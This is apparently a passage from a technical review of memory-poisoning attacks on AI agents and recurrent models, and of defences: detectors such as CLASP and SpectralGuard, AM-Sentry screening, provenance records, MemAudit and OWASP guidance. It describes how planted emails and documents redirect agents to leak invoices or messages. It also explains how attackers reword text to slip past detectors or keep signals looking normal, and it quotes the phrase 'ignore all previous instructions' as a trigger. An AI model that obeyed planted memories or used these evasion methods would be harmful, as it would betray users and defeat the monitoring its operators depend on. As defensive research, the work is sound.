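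Letta's results with the plain text show that sessions can be far from independent. The poison affected 15% of later sessions, and each sequence had between seven and eight of them on average. If the sessions were independent, about 70% of sequences should have been affected at least once, but only 17% were. The poison had no effect in most sequences, and in the rest the agent kept following the instruction.

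An agent that ignores a hostile instruction may still save it. With the plain text, the agents obeyed immediately in only 21–25% of runs, but four of the five systems stored at least part of the poison nearly every time. Stored poison wasn't always retrieved. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the poison exactly, but its search returned extracted facts that omitted it.

In sequences that mixed different kinds of work and ran for up to 60 sessions, the poison affected four systems less often as the sessions went on. Letta stayed at about 15%, probably because it always loads its core memory. But when the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8% and the poison never affected a later task. Memora was affected in only 5% of later sessions under these conditions, yet 45% of its sequences had at least one such session,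 so a low rate per session can still mean that many users are harmed at least once.

The poison persists partly through copies. With the optimised text, 63% of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one entry that a later session had created or rewritten.

### Would the agent have gone wrong anyway?

Agents make mistakes even without an attacker, so a failure after an attack isn't necessarily caused by it. In *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each later task twice from the same starting point, once with a clean memory and once with an altered one. In one example, the clean memory states that refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval, and the altered one states that the account already has that approval.

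They score each run by the share of the task's requirements that the agent fails to meet, $L$, and define counterfactual memory regret (CMR) as the average difference:

$$\mathrm{CMR}=\mathbb{E}\left[L^{\text{edit}}-L^{\text{clean}}\right]$$

A value of 0.10 means that the altered memory caused the agent to miss ten percentage points more of the requirements.

Their attack success rate counts the pairs in which the clean run succeeds and the altered run fails. This can be misleading when an agent is unreliable. If an agent succeeds half the time at random, a quarter of the pairs will count as successful attacks even if the memory has no effect. Another quarter will show the reverse, a failed clean run and a successful altered run. CMR subtracts these, giving zero.

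Something like this seems to have happened on AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks. With GPT-4o, MINJA had a success rate of 13.6% and InjecMEM 12.5%, but their CMRs were −0.097 and −0.072. Both intervals include zero, so there is no good evidence that either attack made the agent worse at its tasks. The same attacks clearly did harm on customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ³-bench, with success rates of 60–63% and CMRs of 0.18–0.19.

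The researchers' method, MemHarm, searches for the alteration that causes the largest loss. It reached a CMR of 0.61 on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Removing the altered fact reduced CMR by 0.34, while removing an irrelevant fact reduced it by 0.02, which supports the claim that the altered fact caused much of the harm. The search needs up to 800 paired runs on copies of the agent that the attacker can reset, and it relies on the victim's tasks resembling those in the search.

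CMR can also miss attacks that leave the user's task intact. On AgentDojo, the requirements describe what the user wanted. An assistant that correctly invoices the customer and also sends a copy to the supplier's address would meet all of them, so this attack could have a CMR of zero. For theft of this kind, it is better to compare how often the attacker's action occurs with and without the planted memory. By that test, Zang and colleagues' attack and the tool-choice attack clearly changed what the agents did.

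### Real products, simulated memory and forced retrieval

The six studies differ in how much of the chain they leave to real software.

| Study | System tested | How the entry got into memory | How it reached the later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Simulated assistants, and writing only on live ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi | Through a document in the writing test, by hand in the later tests | Simulated retrieval, then forced retrieval to measure use |
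| Tian and colleagues | MemoryOS and MemGPT with small open models | The software logged the attacker's message | The software's own retrieval |
| Xu and colleagues | Test agents built with LangChain and LlamaIndex | Through an injected message | Retrieval from a nearly empty memory in the main test |
| Zang and colleagues | Three open-source agent frameworks and four memory systems | Through a tool result | The software's own retrieval among 1,000 entries |
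| Yang and colleagues | Five open-source memory systems | Through a tool result | The software's own retrieval |
| Zou and colleagues | Test agents with six kinds of memory, and isolated copies of OpenClaw and Hermes | Through the agent's normal way of saving | The agent's normal way of reading |

None of the six studies followed a planted memory through all three stages in a live commercial product. Zou and colleagues came closest in their trials on OpenClaw and Hermes, where they ran the released software on isolated machines. They transferred only the saved memory from the process that wrote it to a new one, so leftover conversation couldn't have caused the later behaviour.

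## Detecting attacks from a recurrent model's internal signals

An operator who suspects an attack on agent memory can search it for the supplier's line about invoices, but a recurrent state contains no text to search. A defender has to measure the model's internal signals while it processes the text. Two detectors from 2026 do this. CLASP uses the outputs of a Mamba model's blocks (its layers), and SpectralGuard uses the transition factors. Both score well in their own tests, but probably neither test measured how well the detector identifies lost memory.

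### How CLASP labels each token

*CLASP* comes from the group that described hidden state poisoning. Its example is an employer whose language model compares job applicants, one of whom may have hidden a trigger in a résumé. CLASP checks each résumé in four steps before the employer's model reads it:

1. A separate copy of Mamba-2.8B reads the résumé. Each of its 64 blocks outputs a vector at every token.
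2. The software reduces these vectors to 409 numbers per token. Of these, 45 are individual vector entries that tend to be unusually active on triggers. The other 364 are summary statistics, such as the mean and the norm, from 26 of the blocks.
3. A classifier called XGBoost, which adds up the verdicts of many small decision trees, turns the numbers into a probability that the token belongs to a trigger.
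4. If any token's probability exceeds a threshold, the software flags the whole résumé.

The developers made three versions of each of 2,483 résumés: a clean version, a version with one or two of 15 harmful triggers, and a version with harmless triggers in the same places. Each harmless trigger copies the form of a harmful one. For example, one harmful trigger is a statement that the model has retained nothing, and its harmless counterpart is a statement that the model has retained everything. The classifier therefore can't succeed just by detecting an inserted line.

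It also gets the numbers for only one token at a time, which stops it from memorising whole triggers. The drawback is that some tokens are ambiguous on their own, such as "System", which could begin a fake alert or an applicant's line about Windows.

The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of attacks caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

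The table gives the results for the main version, which keeps the 200 most useful numbers.

| Test | F1 by token | F1 by document |
|---|---|---|
| Known triggers in new résumés | 0.959 | 0.993 |
| One trigger left out of training, average of 15 tests | 0.906 | 0.969 |
| Five similar triggers left out, average of 3 tests | 0.792 | 0.916 |
| The hardest of those three groups | 0.787 | 0.822 |

The hardest group mixes special control tokens with messages about deleted or redacted memory.

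The scores for new triggers somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice. For each test, the developers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on that test's own data, which a defender facing an unknown attack couldn't do. The best threshold for labelling tokens fell from 0.36 on known triggers to between 0.06 and 0.26 on the new groups, and the developers warn that a threshold tuned on known triggers will miss more of the new ones. The tests that held out one trigger also included the other 14, which diluted any failures on the held-out one.

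CLASP processes 1,032 tokens per second with one GPU and 32 processor cores, so an average résumé takes about 1.2 seconds and a million-token context would take 16 minutes. The developers didn't test CLASP against attackers who know about it, and they acknowledge that someone could use its scores to refine a trigger until the detector misses it.

### Wording or damage

Because CLASP runs its own copy of Mamba, it can screen text for any model, including one whose internals are inaccessible. But it never inspects that model's state, and the same text can affect two models differently. The mock system alert barely harmed Mamba, raised Mamba-2's score and lowered Nemotron's accuracy by about ten points. CLASP would classify the alert the same way in all three cases.

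CLASP's training labels are also doubtful for Mamba itself. In their later revision, Le Mercier and colleagues found that two of their standard triggers that CLASP labels harmful, the mock alert and a plain order to ignore all previous instructions, had no significant effect on Mamba. A third trigger labelled harmful, the end-of-text marker, scored zero on Mamba because of the parsing error. CLASP labels the fake completion stating that the content is safe and has been kept as harmless, but this trigger lowered Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 points. In the same search, at least six of the triggers labelled harmful lowered accuracy by less than that, although the differences are within the noise.

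CLASP still tells the two sets apart. It caught 99.4% of the résumés with known triggers, so it must have caught nearly all of those with the mock alert. The alert barely affects Mamba's answers, so CLASP can't be distinguishing it from its harmless counterpart by damage to memory. The classifier may instead detect how Mamba represents the ideas of forgetting, deleting and overriding. This explanation fits its repeated false alarms on the word "Write", which appears in none of the harmful triggers. The developers suggest that Mamba links the word with overwriting files.

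Detecting wording can still be useful. An employer would want to know that a résumé contains an order to ignore all previous instructions, even if the order had no effect. But if CLASP mainly detects wording, it should be compared with an ordinary text classifier trained on the same triggers, and the developers report no such comparison. *Spectral Guardrails* argues that text classifiers depend on quirks of wording that disappear when an attacker paraphrases, and proposes a signal from the model's attention weights instead. That signal would cover only the attention layers of a hybrid model, because recurrent layers have no attention weights.

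CLASP's developers tested it only on handwritten triggers. A fairer test of damage would label each trigger by its measured effect on memory and include the optimised nonsense strings that overwrite Mamba's first layer without mentioning memory.

### What SpectralGuard measures

Bonetto's SpectralGuard monitors the mechanism of erasure more directly, because it reads the transition matrices of the model it protects. At each token, it computes a layer's spectral radius $\rho$, which for Mamba is the largest transition factor. The simplest version blocks the input if $\rho$ falls below 0.30 at any of the last ten tokens. The full version passes measurements from all 24 layers of a small Mamba model to a logistic regression classifier, and slows the model by about 15%.

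Bonetto also built an attack for it to detect. The attacker has the model's weights and uses gradients to change a prompt over 50 steps, lowering the sum of $\rho$ over its tokens at each step. The average $\rho$ fell from 0.98 to 0.32. At that value, even the slowest-decaying component would keep about 0.001% of its content after ten tokens.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
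|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling stored pairs | 72.3% | 19.8% | 52.5 |
| Questions about long documents | 68.4% | 23.1% | 45.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.3% | 18.7% | 42.6 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 48.0% | 12.0% | 36.0 |

Bonetto summarises the drop as 42 to 53 points, which leaves out the result for code. The bigger problem is that the accuracy before the attack looks too high for a model with 130 million parameters and no instruction tuning, which would normally solve almost none of the mathematics or coding problems. The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of where the collapse happens, with the first few layers resisting the attack in one and among the worst affected in the other. The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, but these numbers are weak evidence of its size.

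### Which attacks the detector caught

The full detector caught 245 of 250 hostile prompts and wrongly flagged 15 of 250 ordinary ones, for an F1 of 0.961. When an attacker who knew how the detector worked imitated normal measurements across the layers, it caught 80% of the attacks and flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, which lowered the F1 to 0.842.

These tests don't seem to have used the attack that lowers $\rho$ to 0.32. Bonetto says a follow-up used the same protocol, and its hostile prompts were texts with shuffled words, compared with ordinary Wikipedia sentences. The average $\rho$ was 0.9090 for the shuffled text and 0.9086 for the ordinary text, so by this measure the shuffled text erased no more than the ordinary text did. A detector that separates the two may simply be recognising shuffled words.

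The version that used one layer's average $\rho$ had an F1 of 0.619 and flagged 67% of ordinary prompts. With equal numbers of hostile and ordinary prompts, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667.

The figure of 0.842 has a similar problem. The informed attacker evades detection by keeping $\rho$ close to normal, but Bonetto argues that any text that keeps $\rho$ high also preserves memory. The paper doesn't report how much these disguised attacks reduced accuracy, so the attacks the detector missed may have been harmless.

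In a separate test on a larger Mamba model, a classifier that looked only at the words became worse at spotting one family of attacks as the attacks did more damage. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.70 as their average reduction in $\rho$ grew from 0.08 to 0.56. This result runs counter to Bonetto's additional claim that attackers have to give up stealth to do damage.

On the hybrid Zamba2, the average $\rho$ was 0.294 for ordinary prompts and 0.256 for hostile ones, so even typical ordinary text falls below the default threshold of 0.30. Bonetto reports an F1 of 0.891 after choosing a new threshold of 0.271. An operator would have to recalibrate the detector for every model.

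### The evasion theorem

Bonetto's case for looking inside the model rests partly on a theorem about detectors that see only its output. According to the theorem, for any such detector and any small number $\delta$, some input passes the detector with probability at least $1-\delta$ and pushes $\rho$ below a critical value of about 0.90 at one or more tokens.

The proof constructs the input by minimising

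$$\sum_t \rho(A_t) + \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(p_t \,\|\, p_t^{\text{benign}}\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, $p_t^{\text{benign}}$ is the distribution after a harmless prompt, and KL measures how much the two distributions differ. The first sum makes the model forget, the second keeps its output looking normal, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

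The theorem needs three assumptions. First, the vocabulary has to contain tokens with large enough step sizes. The proof treats step sizes as continuous, even though the vocabulary is finite. Second, the search has to find an input that does well on both sums, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. Third, the detector has to pass any output close enough to normal. A detector that flags everything doesn't do this, so the theorem can't hold for every detector.

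Even with these assumptions, the theorem shows only that each detector has some input that evades it. It doesn't provide one input that evades every detector, and a detector that misses some inputs could still catch most real attacks. Bonetto draws this distinction but calls the result an impossibility in the paper's introduction. SpectralGuard also misses some inputs, since the informed attacker evaded it a fifth of the time.

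The guaranteed damage is also small. A single token with a $\rho$ of 0.89 satisfies the theorem, and the slowest component then loses only 11% of its content.

Keeping the output normal also limits the attack. If the office assistant has lost the user's rule about invoices, its output will look normal only until it has to apply the rule. A defender could therefore place a known fact early in the prompt and occasionally ask the model for it. If an input had erased most of the state, the model would probably fail this check, which uses only outputs. The check wouldn't work well on a hybrid, because the KV cache could supply the fact after the recurrent state had lost it.

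### One slow component can hide the loss of the others

Each layer of the small Mamba model has 1,536 channels with 16 components each. Because Mamba's transition matrix is diagonal, $\rho$ measures only the slowest-decaying of these 24,576 components. If one component kept 99% of its content at a token and all the others kept 1%, $\rho$ would be a healthy 0.99 even though the layer had lost nearly all its content.

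A trained model may not allow anything so extreme, because the components of a channel share a step size. But a milder version happens within a single channel. With the initial decay rates of −1 to −16, a token that multiplies the slowest component by 0.9 multiplies the fastest by $0.9^{16}$, or about 0.19. After six such tokens, the slowest component keeps 53% of its content and the fastest keeps 0.004%, yet $\rho$ would not trigger an alarm set at 0.30. In Mamba-2, a single slow head can hide the erasure of all the others in the same way.

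An attacker could also erase the state gradually. After two hundred tokens with a $\rho$ of 0.95, even the slowest-decaying component keeps less than 0.004% of its content. Bonetto suggests a longer window for such attacks, but the simple alarm uses the lowest value in the window, which would still be 0.95 in a longer one.

Adding up the step sizes would solve both problems, because their sum and a component's decay rate determine how much of an earlier input's direct contribution remains. A defender could keep a running total for each channel, starting at the end of the operator's instructions, and use it to calculate how much of those instructions each component still held. Updating the totals would take one addition per channel per token. A long harmless document would eventually set off the same alarm, because it also erases the state.

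Bonetto acknowledges that SpectralGuard would miss an attack that corrupts particular components while keeping $\rho$ high. Bonetto's guarantee of detecting every attack assumes that all damaging attacks lower $\rho$ below the threshold. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models*, describes three classes of attack (spectral, stateful and capacity), so monitoring $\rho$ would at best cover one of them.

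### False alarms when attacks are rare

A third of CLASP's test documents contained an attack, as did half of SpectralGuard's test prompts. Real attacks are probably much rarer, which makes a given alarm less likely to be correct. If a share $\pi$ of documents contain an attack, and the detector catches a share $R$ of attacks and flags a share $f$ of ordinary documents, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

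Suppose a company screens 100,000 documents, 100 of which contain an attack. The false-alarm rates for CLASP below follow from its reported precision and recall.

| Detector and test | Attacks caught, $R$ | False-alarm rate, $f$ | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASP, known triggers | 99.4% | 0.4% | 99 | 400 | 20% |
| CLASP, hardest new group | 82.6% | 9.2% | 83 | 9,200 | 0.9% |
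| SpectralGuard, unaware attacker | 98% | 6% | 98 | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| SpectralGuard, informed attacker | 80% | 10% | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

With an F1 of 0.993, four out of five alarms would still be false. A person could review about 500 flagged documents, especially because CLASP marks the suspicious tokens, but not 9,000. The real false-alarm rate could be lower than in CLASP's test, because half of the unattacked documents there contained a line designed to resemble an attack. But it could be higher on contracts or support tickets, since the developers tested only résumés.

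False alarms can hurt people as well as waste time. CLASP's most common mistakes involve semicolons, dashes and the word "I", which some applicants may use more than others. Its developers therefore advise against rejecting documents automatically.

### Signs of erasing and planting

The transition factors are the most direct sign of erasure if the monitor tracks all of them over time, not just the largest at each token. They show how much of an earlier input's direct contribution remains in each layer, but not whether the model still needs that content or whether a hybrid's KV cache also holds it. CLASP's signal is less direct, since it reacts to at least one text that erases almost nothing.

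Neither detector is designed to find planted content. An input can add content to the state while erasing very little, and $\rho$ then stays near 1, which SpectralGuard treats as normal. An attacker who plants content also wants $\rho$ to stay high afterwards, so that the content lasts. If the supplier's document stated in ordinary prose that copies of invoices go to the outside address, SpectralGuard would probably not flag it. The triggers CLASP targets only make the model forget, and its developers recommend running a separate prompt injection detector alongside it.

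Other internal signals might help. Liu, He and colleagues trained simple classifiers on language models' intermediate hidden states in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. The classifiers recognised features linked to harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model had written anything. But those prompts ask for harmful content. A request to send a copy of an invoice to another address is ordinary, and it is harmful only because it came from the supplier instead of the user. A recurrent state keeps no separate record of who wrote what.

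In the grid-world experiment, Yang and colleagues found the memory cells that held the attacker's goal, but they knew the trigger and could compare runs with and without it. A defender who suspected a document could try the same comparison, but no published detector appears to find planted content in a state space model without a known trigger or a suspected document.

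## Screening and auditing agent memory

People can usually read an agent's memory, but reading an entry may not reveal that it is false. Suppose an office assistant agent has saved a note that a supplier's billing address has changed. The note would read the same whether the change was real or an attacker had made it up, with no command or odd characters to reveal the attack. To tell the difference, a defender has to know where the information came from or check it with the supplier.

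Defenders can screen text before the software saves it, and record each entry's provenance, meaning its source and what the system derived from it. They can also limit what a retrieved memory can authorise. If the agent behaves suspiciously, they can audit the store to find the entries responsible.

### Prompt injection detectors on memory attacks

The simplest way to screen text is to reuse a detector built for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four such detectors (PromptArmor, PIGuard, DataFilter and CommandSans) on MPBench's hostile texts and on harmless ones. PromptArmor prompts a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters to look for injected text. The last two columns separate attacks that use commands or repetition from those that look like ordinary facts, past tasks or procedures.

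| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Caught: commands or repetition | Caught: plausible content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained on memory attacks | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
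| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as hostile ones. PromptArmor did best, but if one text in 1,000 were hostile, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Every detector also missed more than half of the plausible content, and an attacker who knew this would avoid commands.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a detector can't recognise an attack that looks like legitimate content. Their results only partly support this. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection of these attacks from 18% to 47%, so some of the original weakness came from its training data. But the retrained detector also flagged more harmless texts, and it still missed most of these attacks.

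AWS, Amazon's cloud company, warns against screening only what arrives through the public interface, because agents also save tool results, messages from other agents and merged memories. It also warns that simple keyword filters miss encoded instructions and look-alike characters.

### GhostWriter and a simulated workweek

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack called GhostWriter and a defence that screens memories as the agent saves them. The attacker can only send the victim an email or calendar invitation. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the attacker a message meant for the colleague.

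The attacker also tries to make the false memory easy to retrieve. They sort a public collection of emails by topic and find the topic closest to the request they want to hijack. They then reword the hostile email until it is similar enough to other emails on that topic.

The researchers adapted five memory designs to work as an office assistant. A-Mem, Mem0, Letta and MemoryOS mostly store facts or past exchanges, while ExpeL stores examples of how the agent completed earlier tasks. Each agent built its own memory from 32 emails and calendar events from an invented five-day workweek. Some of these emails and events changed earlier plans. The researchers restored each agent's clean memory before every attack.

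Researchers ran 16 attack scenarios five times each, with four language models. Every scenario had a directive version, which gives orders, and a descriptive version. In one descriptive email, the attacker introduces an outsider as a new colleague who handles records, then politely asks the user to include that person in messages to clients.

On average, about 98% of the attacks got into memory. They failed only with Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite text before saving it. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents retrieved the poison 79–100% of the time. The lowest retrieval rates were 57% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 65% with Llama 3.1 8B. The poison changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time on average. ExpeL was the most resistant, at 28–63%, probably because it uses memories as examples instead of facts.

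The retrieval rates are probably higher than they would be in a long-used assistant, because the poison competed with memories of only 32 events and the researchers tested it with a request that matched the attack.

Existing detectors did even worse here than on MPBench. DataFilter caught none of the hostile texts. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of the directive versions but only 6% of the descriptive ones.

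### AM-Sentry's rules for saving and loading

The defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model score each candidate memory and then applies a fixed rule to the scores. It comes in three versions. The lightest asks only whether the memory would be useful. The middle version calculates a usefulness score $U$ and a risk score $V$:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1-o)$$

Here $u$ is the memory's value for future tasks and $r$ is its reliability. The type score $t$ is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score $o$ is 1 for a statement by the user, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted email. The software saves the memory if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

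An instruction in an untrusted email has a risk of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the rule rejects it. A false address in the same email has a risk of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which passes the risk test. Contact information can never score above 0.1, whatever its source. If the judge treated the office assistant's supplier like a client, even the supplier's instruction would pass, with a risk of 0.5. These scores probably help explain why the middle version still let at least 70% of descriptive attacks into memory with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini.

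The strictest version scores each entry on seven items, including its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could redirect messages or leak information. A bad score for potential harm is enough to reject the entry. If the entry passes, a second model checks whether hostile text has manipulated the first. This version let in an average of 15% of descriptive attacks with the three stronger models, but 77% with Llama, which handled the checklist poorly.

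AM-Sentry can also screen memories as the agent retrieves them, dropping any that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With this screening and the strictest saving rule, the share of attacks that changed behaviour fell to below 12% with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama.

Screening reduced measured usefulness only slightly. On questions about the workweek, the A-Mem agent's answers overlapped less with the correct ones, typically by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. It chose the right tool about as often as before. ExpeL lost more usefulness as the rules became stricter, and Llama blocked many useful memories. Saving a memory can also require two extra model calls.

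These averages may hide the most important errors. A filter for redirected messages is most likely to wrongly reject genuine changes of address, and Torres and colleagues don't report those cases separately. They chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. An informed attacker could reword an email until a private copy of AM-Sentry accepted it.

### Recording where a memory came from

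AM-Sentry's source scores are useful only if the software knows each memory's source. *Input threats*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, suggests logging that source, along with which agent or session wrote the memory, when, and to which store, and a summary or hash of the content. A hash is a short fingerprint of the text that reveals later changes, though it can't show whether the text was true.

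A simple source label would be misleading in several known attacks. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, the false memory was saved after the user gave an ordinary reply, so a log might name the user as the source. The links Microsoft found deliver their prompts as the user's own messages, and MINJA gets the agent to write the false reasoning itself. To catch these attacks, provenance records have to include everything that influenced a memory, not just who triggered the save. Even accurate provenance can miss an attack, because the attacker in GhostWriter may be a real colleague or contractor.

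A person could review new entries instead. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for agent memory with a field for the source and an optional approval step. In that step, the reviewer sees how a proposed entry would change the memory, and the agent can't retrieve the entry until the reviewer approves it. A reviewer who sees the supplier's old and new addresses side by side might call the supplier. But the interface can also learn to approve entries automatically after the reviewer makes enough consistent decisions, and an attacker might exploit this by sending several harmless updates first.

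Attackers can also target the scores that decide which memories an agent sees. Munirathinam simulated a system that combines search results from several memory stores, one of which the attacker controls. The hostile store put up to 50 of its own entries at the top of its results. When the system ranked entries by their highest score in any store, only 50% of the correct entries appeared in the top five results. All of them appeared there when the system ignored the stores' scores and used only their rankings:

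$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{60 + r_i(d)}$$

where $r_i(d)$ is the position of entry $d$ in store $i$'s results. The hostile store's top entry gets at most 1/61, or about 0.016. An entry that comes second in two honest stores gets 2/62, or about 0.032, and beats it. This protects against a hostile store but not against a hostile document, because memorywire by default saves each new memory to every store. All of the stores would then return the supplier's line.

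Another proposal is to trust entries less as they age. *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, a blog post by the developer Velida, sketches a rule that multiplies an entry's trust score by $e^{-0.01d}$ after $d$ days and drops unverified entries that fall below 0.5. An unverified entry that started with full trust would last 69 days. The supplier's line would still score 0.96 on Friday, so the rule would limit repeated harm but not prevent the first incident.

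### Limiting what a memory can authorise

A false memory does less damage if it can't authorise an action. In *Memory security best practices*, the memory company Zep says that a memory is evidence for a decision, never an instruction or a permission. Developers should therefore keep retrieved memories out of the system prompt and have the application decide whether a proposed action can go ahead. Hermes, by contrast, loads saved memory into its system prompt.

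OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack that Cisco researchers found against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A hostile code repository could get the agent to suggest installing a software package. If the user approved, the attacker's text reached the agent's saved memory and from there its system prompt, where it affected later projects. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt. This closed off the most trusted route, but the attack had also reached the settings for hooks, scripts that can run during every interaction.

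Moving memories out of the system prompt doesn't stop a model from following them. Xu and colleagues found that an agent may follow a stored preference even when told that the operator's rules come first. A check in the software is more reliable. The office assistant's email tool could refuse to send an invoice to any address the user hadn't approved, whatever the model had read in memory. This would stop the supplier's attack even if the false note stayed in the store. It wouldn't help if the harm came from the agent's advice, such as recommending a company that had planted a memory calling itself a trusted source, because the software would have no action to block.

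### Finding the entry responsible with MemAudit

If an attack gets past these checks, someone has to find out which memory caused it. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, propose a method that starts from harmful behaviour that someone has already noticed:

1. The auditor collects the requests that led to harm and the memories that the agent retrieved for each.
2. For each retrieved memory $m$, the software removes it, reruns the request and measures how much the harm falls:

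$$\mathrm{CMIS}(m) = h(q, y) - h(q, y_{-m})$$

where $q$ is the request, $y$ the original answer, $y_{-m}$ the answer without $m$, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

3. A language model trained to recognise contradictions compares memories on similar subjects. Each memory gets an anomaly score, which adds up its contradictions with its neighbours, weighted by how similar the subjects are:

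$$\mathrm{CAS}(m_i) = \sum_j w(m_i, m_j)\,\mathrm{sim}(m_i, m_j)$$

4. The software puts the two scores on a common scale, gives the first a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and removes the memories with the highest totals.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on two versions of MINJA. In one, poisoned memories made an agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about food. In the other, they made a shopping agent buy a particular brand of dental product. With GPT-4o, the attacks changed the agent's behaviour in 70% and 83% of cases before the audit and in none afterwards. Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference. When the audit used only one of its two scores, the attacks still worked 28–50% of the time.

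The test made the audit easier than it would be in practice. The researchers measured harm by checking for the wrong labels that the attack produces, or for a purchase of the attacker's chosen product. In the office example, this would be like knowing the outside address before the audit starts. The researchers also retested the agent on the same tasks they had used for the audit.

The result also depends heavily on the weights. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 on the first score instead of 0.6, the attacks still worked in 19–40% of cases. A defender facing an unknown attack couldn't tune the weight this way.

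MemAudit also fails abruptly as the share of poisoned memories grows. On the questions, it stopped nearly all attacks when poison made up 20% of the memory, but at 25% the attacks worked 40–70% of the time. The shopping agent showed a similar change between 15% and 24%. (The DeepSeek results at 20% are inconsistent, with a success rate of 10% in one table and zero in another.) Tan and colleagues attribute the change to poisoned memories beginning to support each other. They don't report how many memories the audit removed, so some of the failures may have occurred because it left some poison behind.

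### Two copies of the same poison

A small example shows how copies defeat the audit. Suppose the office assistant has three memories about invoices. One is the user's rule against sending them outside the company, and the other two are copies of the supplier's instruction to send them to an outside address. Either copy is enough to make the assistant leak an invoice. Suppose also that each copy fully contradicts the user's rule, the copies agree with each other, and all three memories have a similarity of 0.8.

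| Memory removed | Does the leak stop? | CMIS | Anomaly score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's rule | No | 0 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.4 |
| First copy | No, the other copy remains | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second copy | No, the other copy remains | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

(The combined score here divides each anomaly score by the largest one before applying the weight of 0.4.)

The first test removes one memory at a time and finds no cause, because the leak continues as long as either copy of the poisoned entry remains. The anomaly score is highest for the user's rule, which contradicts both copies, while each copy contradicts only the rule. The audit would therefore delete the user's rule first and leave both copies in place.

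With more genuine memories on the subject, the anomaly score would correctly rate the poisoned copies as more anomalous than the genuine entries. If four entries supported the user's rule, each copy would contradict four entries, while each genuine entry would contradict only two. The score's accuracy therefore depends on the share of poison among memories on the same subject, which could be high even if poison makes up a tiny part of the whole store. Copies can also appear without any effort by the attacker, as in the MemoryDojo experiments.

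Removing both copies at once would stop the leak and identify the cause. However, five retrieved memories have 10 possible pairs and 31 possible combinations, and testing each one requires another run of the agent. Provenance records would shorten the search. If they showed that both copies came from the supplier's document, the auditor could test them together. Munirathinam reports that provenance was also the most useful feature for recovering a poisoned store in a companion benchmark, PurgeBench.

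### OWASP's guidance on memory poisoning

OWASP drew on more than 100 experts for its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of major security risks. The entry on memory and context poisoning, ASI06, has nine guidelines, which Velida quotes and discusses. The table summarises each guideline beside the most relevant experiments. "No direct test" means that none of the attack studies appears to have tested the recommended control on its own.

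| OWASP's guideline | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Encrypt data and restrict access to it | Would not stop hostile documents, which use the agent's own access |
| Scan new memories and model outputs before saving them | MPBench's detector tests and AM-Sentry |
| Keep users and subject areas separate | No direct test, but MINJA depends on shared memory |
| Use only authenticated, curated sources and limit how long data is kept | No direct test |
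| Record sources and look for suspicious updates | AM-Sentry's source scores, tested only as part of a larger system, and MemAudit's anomaly score, which on its own left attacks working 32–50% of the time |
| Keep the agent's own output from automatically entering trusted memory | No direct test, but MemoryDojo shows that poison spreads through later writes |
| Run adversarial tests, keep snapshots and have people review risky actions | Attack benchmarks exist, but no direct test of human review |
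| Let unverified memories expire | No direct test |
| Require two signs of trust before loading high-impact memories | AM-Sentry's retrieval screen considers the source, but no direct test of the two-part rule |

Scanning entries before saving them is the best-tested control, and its results range from poor to good depending on what the scanner looks for. Velida's suggested scanner searches for phrases such as an order to ignore previous instructions, so it would miss a false billing address. The two-part rule could stop such an entry if one of the signs were a person's confirmation. But Velida's sketch also accepts any entry less than a day old in place of that confirmation, so new poison could pass without anyone checking it.

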